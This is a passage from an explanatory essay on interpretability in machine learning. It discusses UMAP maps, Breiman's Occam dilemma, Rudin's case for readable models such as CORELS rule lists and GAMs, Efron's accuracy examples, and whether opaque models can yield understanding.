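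Both approaches start from groups on the map. If UMAP has split one cell type in two, they will describe each half and usually find some variable that differs. They also don't explain why UMAP placed the points where it did. Suppose a cluster differs from its surroundings by 5 units in one marker gene and by 1 unit in each of 200 other genes. A tree needs only the marker gene to identify the cluster, so it leaves out the other 200. But the squared distance between the two averages is 25 + 200 = 225, and the omitted genes account for eight-ninths of it.

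*Parametric UMAP* makes positions easier to explain because it trains a neural network to calculate the coordinates from the input variables. Ordinary UMAP has no such formula, so gradient-based explanation methods don't apply to it, as Lai and colleagues note. With the network, an analyst can compute how far, and in which direction, a small increase in one gene's expression would move a cell. A single coordinate's gradient means little because the axes are arbitrary, but movement towards a particular cluster can be informative.

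The gradient shows how the trained network would place a slightly different cell. It does not show why training put the cluster where it is, because that depended on the links and positions of all the other cells. The analyst also has to explain the neural network as well as the map.

### Maps of other opaque models

Researchers also use UMAP to inspect other models by mapping a network's internal values or the SHAP scores of its outputs. A cluster on such a map may come from the data, the model or UMAP itself.

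Lin and Fukuyama used UMAP to map the SHAP scores that separated their two reasons for belonging to one class. The map for the single decision tree also had many tiny clusters scattered around the main ones. When they coloured the points by leaf, they found that each of these clusters corresponded to one of the tree's leaves. With real patients, a doctor might have mistaken them for subtypes of a disease. To interpret the main clusters, Lin and Fukuyama compared the averages of the original inputs in each one.

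In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that decodes radio signals. They recorded the values in one of its last layers for many simulated signals, then clustered them with and without first using UMAP to reduce the data to five dimensions.

| | With UMAP | Without UMAP |
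|---|---|---|
| Signals that the program put in a cluster | 24,000 | 19,000 |
| Number of clusters | 1,176 | 139 |
| Physical meaning | None clear | Some clusters of very noisy or very clean signals |

Tuononen and colleagues suspect that UMAP split the data into clusters with no physical counterpart. They could not prove it, because nobody knows the true clusters, and the 1,176 clusters might reflect something other than the simulation's noise, speed and delay settings. But the results after UMAP were also erratic. In another layer, the number of clusters fell from 579 to 2 when the minimum cluster size was raised from 7 to 9, then rose to 236 when it was raised to 11.

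Two-dimensional UMAP maps were more useful in the same study. They showed the signals along a continuous path from noisy to clean, and this order appeared in more than one layer and with several ways of preparing the values. The simulation had set each signal's noise level, so the researchers could colour the points by noise level, which UMAP had not been given. The gradual order also fits conventional receivers, which adjust continuously to noise instead of switching between separate modes.

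## Whether accuracy requires an opaque model

People accept opaque models mainly because they expect more accurate predictions in return. The essay in which Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability contains the best-known argument for this exchange. He called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler is better. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

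- The most accurate predictors are generally complex.
- People can't read complex predictors.
- A more accurate model gives more reliable information about how nature produces the data.
- Analysts should therefore find the most accurate model they can, and extract information from it afterwards.

For Breiman this removes the dilemma, because the goal of an analysis is "not interpretability, but accurate information", and reading a model is only one way to get information. In one example, he grew a forest to classify 345 patients by the severity of their liver trouble, then used it to calculate how similar the patients were to one another. The severe cases fell into two groups, one with high values on three blood tests and one with low values. A standard logistic regression, which has a single weight for each test, would not have revealed the two groups. But the forest misclassified 28% of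 the patients, so by Breiman's own standard the groups need follow-up before they count as a reliable finding.

Breiman also pointed to physics, where researchers accept equations that are extraordinarily hard to interpret, and learn what they can from them. But the symbols in those equations have agreed meanings, which hidden units lack.

It is roughly true that people can't read complex predictors, if "complex" means having no short description. Breiman's claims about accuracy are more doubtful.

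### Readable models that keep up

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Rudin's main example predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of three rules applies:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences.
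- The person has more than three earlier offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules and the proprietary COMPAS program, which needs more than 130 inputs, had similar rates of false alarms and missed cases. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

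The comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence about forests and networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and no learning algorithm tuned it for accuracy. Rudin's work on New York's electrical grid is a closer test. The algorithms in that project differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. Because engineers could read the simpler models, they could point out problems in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

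An algorithm called CORELS found the three rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ (lambda) is the accuracy that the user would give up to remove one rule. If λ is 0.01, three rules with an error of 35% score 0.38, which is better than the 0.40 for ten rules with an error of 30%. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute. Greedy algorithms aren't guaranteed to find the best list, and Rudin warns that they might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate.

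Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman underrated simple models. He gave trees a B for accuracy, but that grade reflected CART, the greedy algorithm that he and three colleagues published in 1984, and there may have been better trees that CART couldn't find. The other simple models he had in mind were linear. In a linear model, the predicted risk of arrest must change by the same amount with every year of age, whereas the real risk falls and then levels off. A generalised additive model (GAM) can fit this pattern because it adds up a separate curve for each input variable, and a person can still read it one curve at a time.

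Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac raised a similar objection to Breiman's essay in 2001. He described a readable scorecard that slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman answered that the company's method was an exception. Rudin considers such cases the norm and gives a general argument for expecting them.

### Noise and the number of good models

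The argument starts from the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. If there are a great many such models, some of them are probably simple. Rudin adds that noise, meaning chance variation in the outcome that the inputs can't predict, makes the effect more likely.

Suppose a complicated rule matches the true pattern in every case and a simple rule matches it in 95% of cases. Without noise, their error rates are 0% and 5%. If chance reverses 30% of the outcomes, their error rates become 30% and 32%. On 200 test cases, the rules would disagree about ten times, and the complicated one would be right in about seven of those. A fair coin lands heads at least seven times in ten tosses 17% of the time, so we couldn't tell from this test which rule is better. Noise also makes the complicated rule harder to learn.

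The argument also holds only if simple models are nearly as accurate as complex ones, and they aren't always. The medical image networks that Lockfisch and colleagues trained show a large Rashomon effect, but a short list of rules about single pixels could hardly approach the accuracy of any of them.

### Where readable models fall behind

For images and language, no readable model approaches the accuracy of the large networks. Rudin accepts this and attributes it to the lack of noise, since the correct label for a photograph of a chair is always "chair". Designers can build some interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy, according to Rudin, but such a network is still far too large for a person to read as a whole.

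Results for data in tables are mixed. Hooker and Mentch cite a 2014 comparison of 179 classifiers on 121 data sets, in which random forests did best overall and took three of the top five places. But a ranking doesn't show the size of the differences, and Rudin recalls that the improvements in such papers were often tiny. In 2025, Rudin judged that small optimised trees and GAMs with few variables are enough for most noisy data in tables. Liu and colleagues analysed a household survey the same year and found that ten rules predicted income nearly as well as 32,000 rules did, which fits Rudin's view fairly well.

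*Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* (Efron, 2020) gives one example where readable models are about as accurate as an opaque one, and another where they are less accurate. In the first, doctors recorded 11 measurements for each of 812 very sick newborns, 207 of whom died. A random forest predicted the deaths with an error rate of 17%, compared with 18% for a single decision tree with eight leaves and 20% for a logistic regression.

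Efron's other data set contains the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, 52 of whom had prostate cancer. He trained each method on half of the men and tested it on the other half. The lasso, the only readable method in the table, is a linear model that uses few variables.

| Method | Mistakes among 51 men |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 1 |
| Boosted trees | 2 |
| Neural network | 7 or 8 |
| Support vector machine | 11 |
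| Lasso | 13 |

The readable method did much worse than the random forest here, although Efron didn't try an optimised tree or a GAM. The neural network, which had 780,736 parameters, also did much worse than the forest, so opacity doesn't guarantee accuracy.

Part of a random forest's accuracy advantage may not depend on its opacity. Hooker and Mentch report that the random choice of variables at each split helps most when the signal is weak, apparently by limiting how closely the forest fits its training data. Adding the same randomness to variable selection in linear models made them substantially more accurate in some cases. An average of linear models is itself a linear model, so this gain doesn't require combining many trees.

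### Accuracy and information about nature

Breiman was right that an inaccurate model is a poor guide to nature, as the logistic regression in his hepatitis example showed, but accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model is a good guide.

Efron explains why with a calculation that uses 25 measurements from a bell curve to estimate the curve's centre, from either their average or their median (the middle value). The median's expected squared error is 57% larger than the average's. When the two are used to predict a 26th measurement, the median's expected squared error is only 2% larger, because nearly all of the error comes from the new measurement's own variation. So two models can predict almost equally well even if one describes the underlying pattern much better.

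The random forest trained on the prostate data used 348 genes. Efron removed all of them and trained a new forest, which used 364 other genes and made no mistakes on the test set. After he removed those as well, a third forest made one mistake. Evidently many genes are weakly related to the disease, and a forest can predict accurately without any particular set of them. Its accuracy is therefore no evidence that its highest-ranked genes are especially important in the cancer.

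The forest's accuracy also depended on how Efron divided the men. He had first divided them at random, and the error was 2%. When he trained the forest on the men with the lowest ID numbers and tested it on the rest, the error rose to 24%, perhaps because the laboratory's methods had changed slightly during the study. He conjectures that models built from many weak signals are especially prone to such losses of accuracy. His logistic regression for the newborns lost less, with its error rising from 20% to 22% on the next year's babies, but the two data sets are too different for this to be a fair test of the conjecture.

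The statistician David Cox raised a related objection in the comments printed with Breiman's essay. Many predictions are about conditions unlike those in the data, such as how many cancers the United States would avoid by cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10%. No test set exists for that question, and Cox thought such predictions need some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed about these cases but complained that Cox left little use for algorithmic models except short-term forecasting.

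Looking back after twenty years, Hooker and Mentch credit much of the progress in understanding random forests to the advice to seek accuracy first. But they insist on asking what process produced the data, because predictive accuracy is a property of the algorithm and needn't reflect how the world works. Statisticians can now calculate confidence intervals for the predictions of some kinds of forest. These intervals describe how much a prediction would vary from sample to sample, and they can miss the truth if the forest's predictions are consistently too high or too low.

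### Understanding the world through an opaque model

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about, rather than the model's complexity.

Sullivan's simplest example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregated cities, which uses two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. If fewer than 30% of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind, it moves to the nearest free square, and the board ends up segregated. People can learn from this without following every coin. But the model explains real cities only if people move for such reasons, and researchers didn't gather evidence of that until years later.

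Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

- One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a great deal about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer, so the link is strong.
- Another predicts 78 medical problems from patients' records. It partly picks up doctors' earlier decisions to order tests, so the link is weaker.
- The last guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photos of each of two men, one gay and one straight, it told them apart 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and other cultural cues, so the link is very weak.

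Because the networks are equally opaque, opacity can't explain why people learn more from one than from another, though it could still limit what they learn from all three. Establishing the link also depends on knowing what a network responds to. Sullivan mentions a classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, which knowing more about wolves would not have revealed. Sullivan accepts that someone has to check for such shortcuts and suggests using saliency maps, but Adebayo and colleagues found that some of these maps look convincing even for a network with random weights.

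Another advantage of Schelling's model over the networks is that its only rule is public, so researchers could check whether people follow it. They can't check a rule in a network's weights until someone has identified it.

### Opaque models as a source of ideas

Philosophers of science distinguish how researchers arrive at an idea from how they justify it. An opaque model can contribute the idea if the justification comes from elsewhere.

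Mathematicians working with Davies and colleagues (2021) suspected a connection between geometric and algebraic properties of knots, so they trained a network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from the geometric ones. The network was right about 78% of the time, which suggested that a connection existed, and its gradients showed that its predictions depended mainly on three geometric quantities. The mathematicians guessed a formula, found counterexamples, corrected it and proved the corrected version. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it holds even though the network is opaque.

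DeVries and colleagues (2018) trained a network to forecast where aftershocks follow an earthquake. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. They then found that three known physical quantities accounted for nearly all of the variation in the network's forecasts, which gave them a way to improve the theory.

The earthquake example is weaker than the theorem because the case for the revised theory is again partly that it predicts well. In both examples, the researchers made progress by finding which quantities mattered, so opacity was an obstacle even to discovery. If three quantities can reproduce nearly all of a network's forecasts, that level of accuracy may not require a network. This defence of opaque models also doesn't cover loan decisions, where the bank acts directly on the output and no proof follows.

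### Opaque compared to what?

If a hospital or a court gives up an opaque model, a person may have to make the decision instead, and people are opaque too. A radiologist can point to a patch that looks like a tumour, or recall earlier patients with the same symptoms. But nobody can inspect the radiologist's brain to confirm that these reasons produced the diagnosis, or to work out how years of training led to it. By the definitions used for networks, the radiologist's judgement is both inference-opaque and training-opaque.

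In some ways a model is easier to examine than a person. An engineer can rerun a model that assesses defendants with only the defendant's age changed, whereas a judge who hears the same case twice will remember the first hearing. A model may also be more accurate. Efron cites a 2019 study in which networks classified images of melanoma better than dermatologists, although the paper recommended further studies, partly because its test images were chosen at random.

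However, people can use information that is missing from the data. The COMPAS score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin points out that judges have to allow for this themselves, although many may not know they need to. People also avoid some mistakes that networks make. One network that read X-rays relied on the word "portable" in the image, which described the equipment rather than the patient. A widely used model also repeats the same mistake everywhere, whereas mistakes vary from judge to judge.

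Human judgement is also opaque, which is a good argument against replacing an accurate network with a less accurate person. The argument is weak if a readable model is as accurate as the network, because the readable model is then better than both. Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable one exists. A milder proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are.

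### What a PCA plot loses

UMAP makes no predictions, so replacing it with a more interpretable method can't reduce predictive accuracy. McInnes and colleagues recommend PCA when interpretability is critical, but a two-dimensional PCA plot can hide groups that UMAP separates.

Suppose ten cell types each have their own marker gene, all equally strong, so that every type is equally far from every other. The differences between the types then spread evenly over nine directions. A PCA plot shows only two, which contain 22% of the variation between types. Even if the ten types are evenly spaced around a ring, adjacent ones are only a fifth as far apart as in the data. The spread within each type doesn't shrink, so the types may overlap. UMAP can draw ten separate clusters because it isn't designed to preserve the distances.

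Real data show a similar loss. Lause and colleagues found that a cell's neighbours on the map predicted its type much better with UMAP than with PCA.

In the example with ten cell types, the loss comes from drawing only two axes. Nine PCA axes would keep all the differences between the types, and each axis would still have loadings relating it to the genes. Nobody can plot nine axes on a page, but a clustering program can use them all, and so can an analyst measuring how far apart the groups on a UMAP plot really are.
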